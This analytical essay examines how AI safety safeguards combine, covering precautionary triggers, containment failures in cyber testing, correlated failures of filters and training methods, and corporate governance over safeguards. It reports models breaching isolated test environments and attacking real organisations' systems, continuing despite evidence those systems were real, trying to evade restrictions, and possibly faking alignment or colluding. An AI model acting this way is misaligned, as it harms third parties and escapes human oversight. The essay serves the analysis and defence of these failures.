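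Under this rule, the company will also restrict some harmless models. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely a model with an unclear result is to be dangerous. Suppose strong safeguards cost $50 million per model and a catastrophe would cost $10 billion. The safeguards cut a dangerous model's chance of causing a catastrophe by 49 percentage points, which is worth $4.9 billion. The company should therefore use them on any model with more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If a catastrophe would cost more than $10 billion, that threshold would be even lower.

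OpenAI took this kind of precaution with Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Without waiting for a firmer answer, OpenAI began tightening the protection of the model's weights, extended monitoring to all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal work with Astra where that work did not yet meet the new security requirements.

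By September 1, further tests had convinced OpenAI that Astra was indeed Critical. If it had waited for that result, it would have spent another three and a half weeks developing the model without the full set of safeguards its framework requires. But the precaution delayed many projects. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that they were still on hold until it could move them to more secure systems.

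Astra is an imperfect example because OpenAI had another reason for caution. It had paused some training after the July attack on Hugging Face, which involved other models. The precaution also depended on tests that gave at least a hint of danger, and they would not have triggered it if Astra had looked harmless.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it reported on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's own work. Its policy required a detailed account of that risk once a model could automate enough AI research. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said in a note on its policy (2026) that this was getting harder to rule out and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore wrote the report anyway, as it had promised to do for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. A report can't prevent sabotage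 by itself, but Anthropic's decision to write this one no longer depended on whether the model had reached the threshold.

Safeguards that are always on still have to suit the danger. A filter for questions about biological weapons would do nothing about a threat nobody had thought of. Broader measures help more in that case. Google at first withheld its Gemini 4 Argon model from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Limiting access means that fewer people could misuse an ability the tests had missed, and it gives the company more time to find that ability.

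### When the test itself does harm

Companies often turn safeguards off for testing. A filter that blocks hacking would hide how well a model can hack, so Anthropic runs many cybersecurity tests without the filters its customers get. This is safe only if the test environment is properly contained, as the company explains in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

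Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, covers four containment failures. The models were doing exercises in which they had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. They had been told that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake in environments built by an outside partner had left the connection open, and the models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

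Anthropic admitted that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the setup of the environment. It found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, a model it had already released, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The tests therefore resembled the theft route in the earlier example, where an attacker had to get past only one layer to cause harm.

The company was also slow to notice. The earliest incident happened in January, but Anthropic began looking only in July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Its first search covered about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents. Anthropic had overlooked another set of runs with internet access, and found the fourth incident there in August while gathering records for METR. A much wider search of about 481 million records then found no other case as serious. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached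 two of the affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which seemed to believe that everything they attacked was part of a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they had pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers reran parts of one incident with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model, Claude Mythos 5, mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

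None of Anthropic's checks before release had revealed misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits. The existing tests had almost no chance of detecting this danger, and repeating them would not have helped. Anthropic has now added such an exercise, in which Mythos 5 took seriously harmful actions in about 80% of runs and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models always stated first that the environment was simulated. This was true, so it is hard to say what they would do in a real one.

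Anthropic paused its outside partners' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own, while it improved the tests' containment. It built a program that watches each run, blocks attempts to break out before they take effect, then ends the task and alerts a person. The company now asks partners to verify the environment's network settings before every test, to state clearly what the model may and may not do, and to check that the exercise has a solution, because a model that can't complete a task will often try another way. METR is also investigating the incidents, at first for eight weeks, with access to Anthropic's records and staff.

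Anthropic says that properly isolating the environments would have prevented all four incidents. OpenAI's models, however, escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the testers had deliberately given it internet access. Meta has disclosed a similar incident, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

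Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argued after the Hugging Face attack that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or testing. This is a problem for any framework in which test results trigger the safeguards, because a new model's first test happens before there are any results. The company has to decide how to contain that test based on something else, such as how capable the previous model was.

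More testing can still be worth its risk. In the earlier example, raising the detection rate from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.049, so the extra tests would be worth running if they added less risk than that. None of the incidents in 2026 came close to a catastrophe, which suggests that the added risk has so far been much smaller. That risk will grow as models become more capable, unless companies contain each new model from the start as though it had already crossed the threshold.

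## Do more layers of oversight make up for weak ones?

Once a model is running, oversight has to catch whatever testing missed. It is the safety dimension most likely to follow the additive rule, because a company can apply several safeguards to the same request: training the model to refuse, a filter on the question, another on the answer, and monitoring of the customer's account for suspicious patterns.

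Bengio and colleagues illustrate this approach, known as defence in depth, with a "Swiss cheese diagram". Each safeguard is a slice of cheese with holes in it, and harm gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up. They compare the approach to infectious disease control, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing each sometimes fail but together prevent many infections.

AI companies do stack their safeguards this way. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, sorts the layers by how they work. Some limit what the model knows, some train it to behave well, some detect dangerous requests and answers, and some restrict who can use the model and what it can reach. *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports that OpenAI combines training with isolation, access controls, and monitoring of Astra's reasoning and actions. Anthropic backs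 up its live filters with more powerful ones that look for attacks afterwards, and pays outsiders who report ways past its defences.

One layer does sometimes catch what another lets through. Training did not stop Claude Opus 5 from occasionally trying to get round its restrictions, but Anthropic found the attempts through internal monitoring. However, Bengio and colleagues also report that attackers still get past current safeguards fairly often, and their definition of defence in depth assumes that the layers are independent. A vaccine and a mask work in different ways, so a virus that gets through the mask is not especially likely to defeat the vaccine. Two filters built from similar AI models may be less independent and miss the same attacks.

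### A cause that disables every layer

Take the three misuse layers from the earlier example, which let harm through with a probability of 0.008 if they fail independently. Now add a 1% chance of a common cause that disables all of them at once. With c as the probability of the common cause, and q as the failure probability of each of n layers otherwise, the risk is

R = c + (1 − c)qⁿ

This gives 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.008, or about 0.018. A fourth layer now cuts the risk by only about a third, to 0.012, compared with four-fifths when the layers were independent. A fifth brings it to about 0.010, and no number of layers takes it below 0.01. On the earlier scale of tenfold cuts in risk, the layers' strengths still add up at first, but the total can never pass 2.

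Once a company has several layers, it may therefore reduce risk more by making the common cause less likely than by adding another layer. With four layers, halving the chance of the common cause lowers the risk from 0.012 to about 0.007, a much larger reduction than a fifth layer would bring.

Something as ordinary as running a test without the safeguards used on released models can remove several layers of defence at once. OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that those safeguards would have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, which came from models it was still testing.

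Testing the layers one at a time would hardly reveal a common cause of failure. In the example, the common cause raises each layer's failure rate from 20% to 20.8%, or from 200 to 208 failures in a thousand attempts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Testing the three layers together would produce about 18 joint failures in a thousand instead of 8. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers testing their safeguards both ways, since separate tests show which part is weak and combined tests show how the whole system behaves. Neither kind of test would find a cause that is absent during testing, such as a later software update that disconnects the filters.

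When there are many attempts, it also matters whether a shared cause of failure affects each attempt separately or all of them at once. With a hundred attempts against six layers, if one request in a hundred is of a kind that no layer recognises, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 64%. If there is instead a 1% chance that somebody has set up the whole system wrongly, so that every attempt succeeds, the chance of at least one success is under 2%. Blind spots that all the layers share are therefore much more dangerous than equally likely breakdowns of the whole system, at least when many people are trying to get past the layers.

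### Is human review another layer?

Adding human review does not always add a layer of oversight. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of dangerous actions, and a person who reviews the flagged actions wrongly approves one in ten. The reviewer never sees the 20% that the monitor missed and lets through another 8%, for a total of 28%. If the monitor blocked everything it flagged, only 20% would get through.

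The reviewer may be worth having, because without one the monitor would also block a lot of harmless work. But the reviewer can't make up for a monitor that misses dangerous actions. Both have to work for the company to stop such an action, so this part of the system is closer to a weakest link than to a sum. A reviewer who checked a random sample of all actions, flagged or not, would add a second layer, but could check only a small share of the actions in a service with millions of users.

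People also tend to trust AI systems too much, which Bengio and colleagues call automation bias. Reviewers who see the monitor's verdict before deciding may repeat its mistakes. They are more likely to catch those mistakes if they have to judge the action first, but they then need more time for each case.

### Which training methods would fail together?

Dung and Mai ask how far techniques for making AI safe share the same weaknesses. They compare seven ways of training or designing a model, and deliberately leave out monitoring and testing. Their analysis therefore covers the model's trained behaviour, which is only one slice of the cheese, though companies may use several techniques to produce it. The seven are:

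- Human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds they prefer more common.
- AI feedback: another model gives the ratings, following written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model will end up better than its supervisor.
- Debate: two models argue opposite sides of a question, and a human judge picks the winner.
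- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker models can do, trains a stronger model on the results, and repeats the process.
- Representation engineering: researchers find the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them.
- Scientist AI: a proposed kind of system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.

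Dung and Mai then consider seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Their table gives these results:

| Condition | Vulnerable techniques | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not or cannot bear the technique's cost | Amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
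| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave widely | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
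| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI | None |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have exactly the same weaknesses, and human feedback shares all of them except vulnerability to collusion. These three are also the easiest to adopt, because they fit the way companies already train their models. Dung and Mai think this explains the shared weaknesses. All three adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities, and all depend on somebody being able to judge its answers.

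Amplification and Scientist AI avoid most of these weaknesses but have much larger practical drawbacks. Amplification needs a person to break up every task, and a Scientist AI would probably be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. Debate and representation engineering have moderate practical drawbacks, and each avoids most of the other's weaknesses. In the table, the only weakness they clearly share is that good behaviour may not carry over to new situations.

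Dung and Mai conclude that relying on the three cheap techniques is very risky, and that research should often favour a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails when the others do. They recommend much more work on combining debate with representation engineering, which the leading companies are well placed to do. Publicly funded projects could use Scientist AI or amplification because they are under less pressure to keep up with competitors. Of the two, they prefer Scientist AI because it needs no human labelling and has no obvious performance limit.

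They also want more research on how training carries over to new situations, because six of the seven techniques depend on it. Political action could make developers more willing to pay for safety and could influence how fast AI develops. They argue that companies should develop and release dangerous models more cautiously if all the available techniques tend to fail together.

A company could not simply apply all seven techniques to one model. Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training and representation engineering combine easily. But debate and amplification assume that a model learns its abilities and its good behaviour together, and Scientist AI needs an entirely different kind of training. So the techniques that would add the most variety are the hardest to combine. Dung and Mai suggest keeping some of them in reserve, in case the current methods run into serious problems.

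### What a comparison on paper can establish

Two techniques can share a weakness and still rarely fail together. Suppose that models fake good behaviour 10% of the time, and that two techniques each fail 50% of the time when models are faking and 1% of the time otherwise. The techniques then fail together about 2.5% of the time, seven times as often as multiplying their overall failure rates would predict. If each failed only 5% of the time when models were faking, they would fail together about 0.03% of the time, less than twice as often as multiplication would predict. Dung and Mai's table could look the same in both cases.

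Their choice of conditions also makes some overlap likely. They looked for general weaknesses, which may affect many kinds of technique, and left out those specific to one technique. This matters less for the comparison between techniques, because the choice did not require human feedback to resemble AI feedback more than it resembles Scientist AI.

Some of Dung and Mai's judgements are shaky. In their table, they mark amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that models trained this way may be prone to both. They also list poor generalisation as a weakness of representation engineering in the table, but a later passage treats the technique as free of this weakness. If the later passage is right, representation engineering and debate would complement each other even better. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and expect evidence to change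 it.

A comparison of this kind is most convincing when it identifies a mechanism. If nobody can tell good answers from bad ones, every technique that relies on such judgements will suffer. That is enough, even without an experiment, to reject the assumption that these techniques fail independently. But it doesn't establish the value of c in the formula, and a company with a c of 0.0001 would be in a very different position from one with a c of 0.1.

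### Measuring how often safeguards fail together

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this for five safeguards that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. One was a set of 174 fixed rules that check the action's text for dangerous patterns, and the other four were AI models acting as judges. Yang tested them on 560 actions that they should have blocked.

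Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of these actions. If they had failed independently, about 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did. The fixed rules missed 13.4%, yet only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of these judges, about what would be expected if they failed independently. If we measure strength by the number of tenfold cuts in the share of actions missed, one judge alone has a strength of about 1. Adding the other judge raises it by 0.3, while adding the rules raises it by 0.9, three times as much, even though the rules are weaker on their own.

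Improving one safeguard can also do nothing for the whole system. When Yang added rules for cloud computing, the rule set's miss rate fell by a fifth, but the rules caught no additional cases that any group of three judges had missed. A company that tested the rules on their own would have recorded a clear improvement.

These figures count an action as caught if a safeguard refers it to a person. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions. If nobody reviews them, that judge's miss rate rises from 1.4% to 9.8%, and it goes from the most accurate judge to an ordinary one.

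The good result for combining rules with a judge has limits. The rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in one collection covering subjects they were not written for. On another research team's examples, where every safeguard missed most cases, the misses of the rules and the judge were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Also, nobody in the study was trying to evade the safeguards. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them, and would then only have to get past the judge.

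### Designing layers that fail differently

If similar safeguards fail together, a company can try to make them more different. It could use a filter from another developer, train one on different data, or add a safeguard that works on a different principle.

Changing the developer seems to help least. Yang's judges from different companies overlapped about as much as those from the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but accurate models made similar mistakes even when their developers and designs differed.

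Models also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Wrong answers in tests and forecasts are not safety failures, but Yang's results suggest that the problem extends to safeguards.

It also affects AI feedback, where one model judges another. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. A judge from another developer would not be marking its own work, but it might still approve mistakes that it would have made itself. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes a similar argument about software. If similar models write, defend and test a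 program, a flaw that they all tend to miss can pass through all three stages.

Diversity can still help when failures are far from independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which programmers working separately had made many of the same mistakes, but had AI agents write the programs, using 23 models and three programming languages. On a million test inputs, two or more of the 48 accepted programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Yet when the programs voted in groups of three, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131.

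Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that accounted for more than half of all individual failures. Voting could not remove a mistake that most of a group shared, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs. Many of the programs had made the same geometrical error, drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Others failed because of an ambiguity in the instructions, which every agent had received. A company that gives two filter developers the same list of dangerous requests should likewise expect both filters to miss whatever is not on the list.

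A safeguard that works on a different principle, as Yang's rules did, looks more promising. An identity check, for instance, does not depend on how a request is worded, so wording that gets past a language model will not necessarily get past the check. Isolating an agent from the internet limits what it can do even if every filter fails. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training can also help, although the Frontier Model Forum warns that models may infer the missing knowledge from harmless material.

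To show that such a design had worked, a company would have to test all its layers on the same attempts and record which attempts each layer missed. A new layer should be judged by how many attempts it catches that all the existing layers missed. The attempts should not have been used to build the safeguards, and some should come from skilled people trying to beat all the layers at once.

Proving independence takes a lot of data. Yang set the standards for independence before the final tests, and after correction for multiple comparisons, no pair of rules and judge met the stricter one. Every pair met the looser one, but so did two judges that clearly overlapped, so meeting it did not show independence. If a test of n attempts produces no joint failure, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. Showing that four layers achieve the joint failure rate of 0.0016 expected under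 independence would therefore take about 1,900 attempts without a joint failure, and showing a rate of one in a million would take three million. For rates that low, a company has to rely partly on an argument about why its layers would fail for different reasons.

The company would also need to repeat the tests as its models change. When Yang used other versions of the judges, their individual miss rates changed a good deal, but the pattern of overlap stayed the same. Over longer periods the overlap may grow, since Kim et al. and Goel et al. both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Two AI filters that usually fail at different times today could fail together more often after the company upgrades both.

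## Can weak governance undo strong technical safeguards?

A company's managers decide which filters to upgrade, how much monitoring to pay for and whether a worrying test result should delay a release. Governance is this power to fund, apply, suspend or override every other safeguard. It doesn't stop attacks directly, but one decision to release a model early can remove several layers at once. Bad governance is therefore a shared cause of failure across safeguards, as theft of the weights is, and adding filters does little good if the same executive can switch them all off.

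The earlier formula for testing needs one more term to include this. If tests detect a danger with probability s, and the company acts on the warning with probability g, the strong safeguards are on only when both happen. The total risk is then

R = s·g·q + (1 − s·g)·r

where q is the risk with strong safeguards and r the risk with ordinary ones. In the earlier example, s was 0.8, q was 0.01 and r was 0.5, which gave a total of 0.108 for a company that always acted on a warning. If executives dismiss one warning in ten, the total rises to about 0.147. The risk that the company removes is s × g × (r − q), so it removes none if its tests never find the danger, if its managers never act, or if its strong safeguards work no better than the ordinary ones.

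Good governance therefore can't make up for a safeguard that doesn't work, but a well-governed company can refuse to release the model. If it refuses whenever tests detect the danger, the risk in the example falls to 0.1, the same as with perfect safeguards, though the company gives up the product. Refusing to release a model does less against theft, because the weights can be stolen once the company has trained it. To prevent theft this way, the company would have to refuse to train the model.

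### Who can overrule the safety staff?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews the risks of new models. OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework confirms that they have this ability. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on every release and on which risks to accept, and the group only makes recommendations. Company leaders appoint the group's chair and members to one-year terms and can make decisions without consulting it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document that explains how the company meets Californian and European law, refers readers to the same rules.

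OpenAI's only stated reason is that the group should not be able to "filibuster", or hold up a decision by delaying its advice. This has some merit, because an executive who doesn't have to wait can stop a dangerous model sooner. But that only justifies letting leaders act alone to stop a model, and the rule also lets them act alone to release one.

OpenAI's board can reverse a decision or order a different one, which the index's recommendation doesn't mention. Its safety and security committee can also demand reports from executives. How much protection these powers provide depends on whether the directors use them. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, sees early signs that the nonprofit behind the company is not overseeing it closely enough. It points out that state attorneys general had secured commitments from OpenAI about this kind of decision,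 such as how soon to resume training after a dangerous incident.

According to the index, it is unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of executives. Google has published part of the answer. Google DeepMind's revised rules (2025) require an "appropriate corporate governance body" to approve the safety case for a dangerous model (the argument that its risks are acceptably low) before general release. Google (2026) names a Launch Review forum that approves model releases, and a council on artificial general intelligence made up of senior Google managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet.

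A forum that approves releases can presumably refuse one, but neither description shows that executives couldn't overrule it. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 revision, calls the revision's new governance section thin and finds little external accountability. The index's criticism therefore seems fair based on what Google has made public, but the company may have an internal veto that outsiders don't know about.

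### Pledges to pause

The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* cautions that the institute has long called for aggressive action on AI risk, and that several of the index's reviewers share its concerns. The evidence also differs between the four companies.

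Anthropic is the clearest case. According to the index, it replaced a commitment to pause unilaterally with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) also reports that Anthropic toned down its pause commitment in February. Anthropic complained that fixed lists of safeguards were too rigid, but that doesn't explain why a pause should depend on competitors.

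OpenAI's pledge is stronger than the index suggests. Its framework still requires it to halt development of a model that reaches the Critical threshold until it has specified good enough safeguards. The reviewers object to another clause, which allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the risk to the world and limit what its own safeguards could achieve. Before lowering its safeguards, OpenAI would have to confirm the release, judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It would also have to remain more protective than the competitor.

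For Google DeepMind and Meta, the case rests mainly on the reviewers' judgement that Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta has retreated from its own pause commitments. The approval rule Google DeepMind described in 2025 covered general release, so it alone would not have stopped the company from continuing to train a dangerous model.

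OpenAI's reason for the competitor clause applies much better to misuse than to loss of control. A malicious customer can choose the company with the weakest filters, so once a rival offers the same dangerous ability without protection, stricter filters at OpenAI achieve little. But a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's own models easier to control. If two companies each ran an independent 5% risk of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 9.8%, and if either company paused, it would fall to 5%. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule out weaker protection against loss of control, but the clause doesn't distinguish between the two dangers.

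A better argument against pausing alone is that a less careful company might take the lead. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has proposed that developers adopt shared limits and show that their safeguards are adequate before going further, but the proposal leaves the exact threshold open. Earlier calls for a pause from Anthropic and OpenAI have a similar weakness, according to the index. They would apply only if several companies in several countries stopped together on verifiable terms, and they don't define what would start or end the pause, so a company gives up very little by endorsing one.

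Yet OpenAI did pause alone, shortly after the index came out. In August 2026, it disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused parts of its development over safety. OpenAI said the security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

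OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume, restarting the large run on August 28 after putting new requirements in place. In April 2025, it had expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical threshold, but Astra reached it before the update. In its September announcement, OpenAI set out what a model like Astra needs and concluded that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. That judgement may well be right, but the framework didn't require anyone outside the company to agree with it.

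### Who else can catch a bad decision?

Boards, internal safety bodies, whistleblowers, outside auditors and regulators can each catch a bad decision, so this part of governance can be additive. Whether it is depends on the powers each one has. Suppose three independent reviewers each wrongly approve a dangerous release 20% of the time. If each has a veto, the release goes ahead only 0.8% of the time, but if one decides and ignores the other two, it goes ahead 20% of the time.

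Vetoes also stop harmless releases. If each of the three reviewers independently blocks one harmless model in ten, together they will block about 27% of them. A company might accept that for its most dangerous models but not for routine updates.

OpenAI has published enough about its rules to compare several of these checks:

| Check | How it learns of a problem | What it can do | What the company's leaders control |
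|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Reviews reports on each covered model | Recommend | Its membership, and whether to consult it |
| Board | Reports from executives, including any it demands | Reverse the decision | Much of its information |
| Employees | Their own work, and summaries of test results on request | Raise concerns | Their jobs |
| Outside evaluators | Access that OpenAI grants | Publish, within confidentiality limits | Their access, and in some cases their pay |

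Employees and evaluators who know about a problem may be unable to stop the release themselves, so they may need to warn the board, which can. The warning prevents harm only if the board acts on it, just as a monitor's alert helps only if the person reviewing it responds. If there is a 50% chance that somebody warns the board and an 80% chance that the board acts on the warning, it stops 40% of bad decisions.

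Employees may have good reason to keep quiet. Of the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. The reviewers welcomed features such as anonymous channels and coverage of safety-framework violations, but even the leading companies scored at or near zero on some measures of how they handle reports, such as standards for investigating them. A good policy may also do little in practice. The reviewers found Meta's policy reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped somebody from criticising it, and for other cases of suppressing dissent.

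Outside evaluators have more freedom to speak, though less than it might seem. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and let the company review its report for confidential material, but changed none of its conclusions as a result. It warned that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. OpenAI's November scheme for embedded assessors has protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication, which may strengthen evaluators' position.

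OpenAI told the institute that external testing had finished only after some period of broad internal use, so even an evaluator with a veto would have been too late to prevent harm during that period.

These checks exist for when the chief executive is wrong, which is also when the chief executive's control over them matters most. An advisory group can correct an honest mistake if the chief executive wants to hear about it, but it can't stop a chief executive who is determined to go ahead. If that chief executive also picks the directors and decides which evaluators get access, the company may have no effective check despite having several formal ones. The same is true if one investor appoints the board and pays the auditors. A good test of independence is who could still block a release that the chief executive wanted.

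At OpenAI, the board has that formal power. Governments can have it too, and a company's leaders have much less control over a government than over their board. In June 2026, according to the index, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. The order did not require anyone at Anthropic to agree, but it came after the public had access.

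OpenAI's changes to its safety staff show why it can be hard to judge a company's governance from outside. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denies disbanding the team. Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle areas such as biological and cyber risk, and OpenAI says the leaders of this work all report to its head of safety. Calcalist reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the aim as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

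The Next Web makes a case for each reading. A central team's warnings may be filed and ignored, whereas specialists who work beside the engineers can get problems fixed. But specialists inside product teams may find it harder to object, and no single team now sees all the risks. Somebody still has to compare the routes to catastrophe and move money to the least defended. On OpenAI's account, that job would fall to the head of safety, so much depends on whether that person can overrule the product teams.

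### When safeguards are hard to remove

Bad governance does less damage to safeguards that nobody can remove quickly. An executive can have a filter turned off in minutes, but restoring dangerous knowledge that the company left out of training takes much longer. The delay gives employees, directors and regulators time to object. Requiring approval from more than one person, which OpenAI lists among its protections for unreleased weights, also makes it harder for anyone to act alone.

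A company that can't be sure of its future leaders should therefore be willing to accept a less effective safeguard if it is permanent. Suppose a filter fails 10% of the time when it is on, and there is a 20% chance that somebody turns it off for good before anyone attacks. Overall, it fails 28% of the time. A permanent, built-in safeguard that fails 25% of the time would be the better choice, although it would do much worse than the filter in a test.

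Safeguards built into a model last only as long as that model. The company has to decide again whether to build them into the next one, and a new chief executive could decide differently. A rule that two people must approve access also gives little protection against a boss who can replace both of them.

Others might argue that governance matters more than any other dimension because it determines what a company builds. A decision not to train a dangerous model prevents theft, misuse and loss of control all at once, which no filter can do. This is a strong reason to give someone the power to refuse to train such a model, but a weaker reason to rank governance first everywhere, because crediting governance with the results of every safeguard it funds would count the same protection twice.

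A more useful question is how much the risk would fall if governance improved and everything else stayed the same. In the example at the start of this section, tests detect 80% of dangers and managers act on 90% of warnings. If managers acted on every warning, the risk would fall from 0.147 to 0.108. Raising the detection rate to 90% instead would cut it slightly further, to 0.103. At a company whose managers act on only half the warnings, the risk is 0.304. Raising that share by ten percentage points would cut the risk to about 0.265, while raising the detection rate by the same amount would cut it only to about 0.280.

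## What does an average safety grade hide?

The AI Safety Index sums up a company's work on safety in one letter. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that publishes it, gets that letter by averaging, so good marks in one area can make up for a bad mark in another. The Summer 2026 edition came out in July and was still the latest in early December. It rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains:

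- Risk assessment (6 indicators): tests for dangerous abilities, by the company and by outsiders
- Current harms (9): safety benchmarks, privacy, past incidents and military use
- Safety frameworks (4): the quality of the company's written policy on severe risks
- Existential safety (4): plans, controls and research for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
- Governance and accountability (4): legal structure and whistleblowing
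- Information sharing (10): openness about models, risks and incidents, and positions on regulation

The institute gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, mostly from public documents, and sent the nine companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew about, without fixed weights for the indicators in each domain. The institute averaged the experts' grades to get a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

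Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the total. Information sharing, which is scored partly on whether the company answered the institute's own survey, counts as much as existential safety. Watermarks and user privacy also affect the grade. The overall grade describes how responsibly a company behaves in general, not only how well it guards against catastrophe.

Some averaging happens before readers see any grade. The institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so a C might mean that they all gave a C, or that half gave a B and half a D. Within a single category, strength in one respect can also offset weakness in another. In existential safety, the reviewers found no explicit safety strategy at Anthropic (D+), OpenAI (D+) or Google DeepMind (D). These companies scored above the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers.

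### The same grades under other rules

The institute uses the American grade scale, on which an A is 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F zero, and a plus or minus moves the grade by about 0.3. Readers can convert the published letters to numbers and combine them in other ways.

| Company | Published score | Mean of the six letters | Geometric mean | Lowest letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.45 | 1.3 |
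| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.05 | 1.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.87 | 1.0 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

For all nine companies, the published score is higher than the letters imply, apparently because the Future of Life Institute rounds down when it turns scores into letters. OpenAI's 2.28 earned a C because a C+ starts at 2.3. In the previous edition, from December 2025, OpenAI scored 2.31 and received a C+, so a fall of 0.03 lowered its grade.

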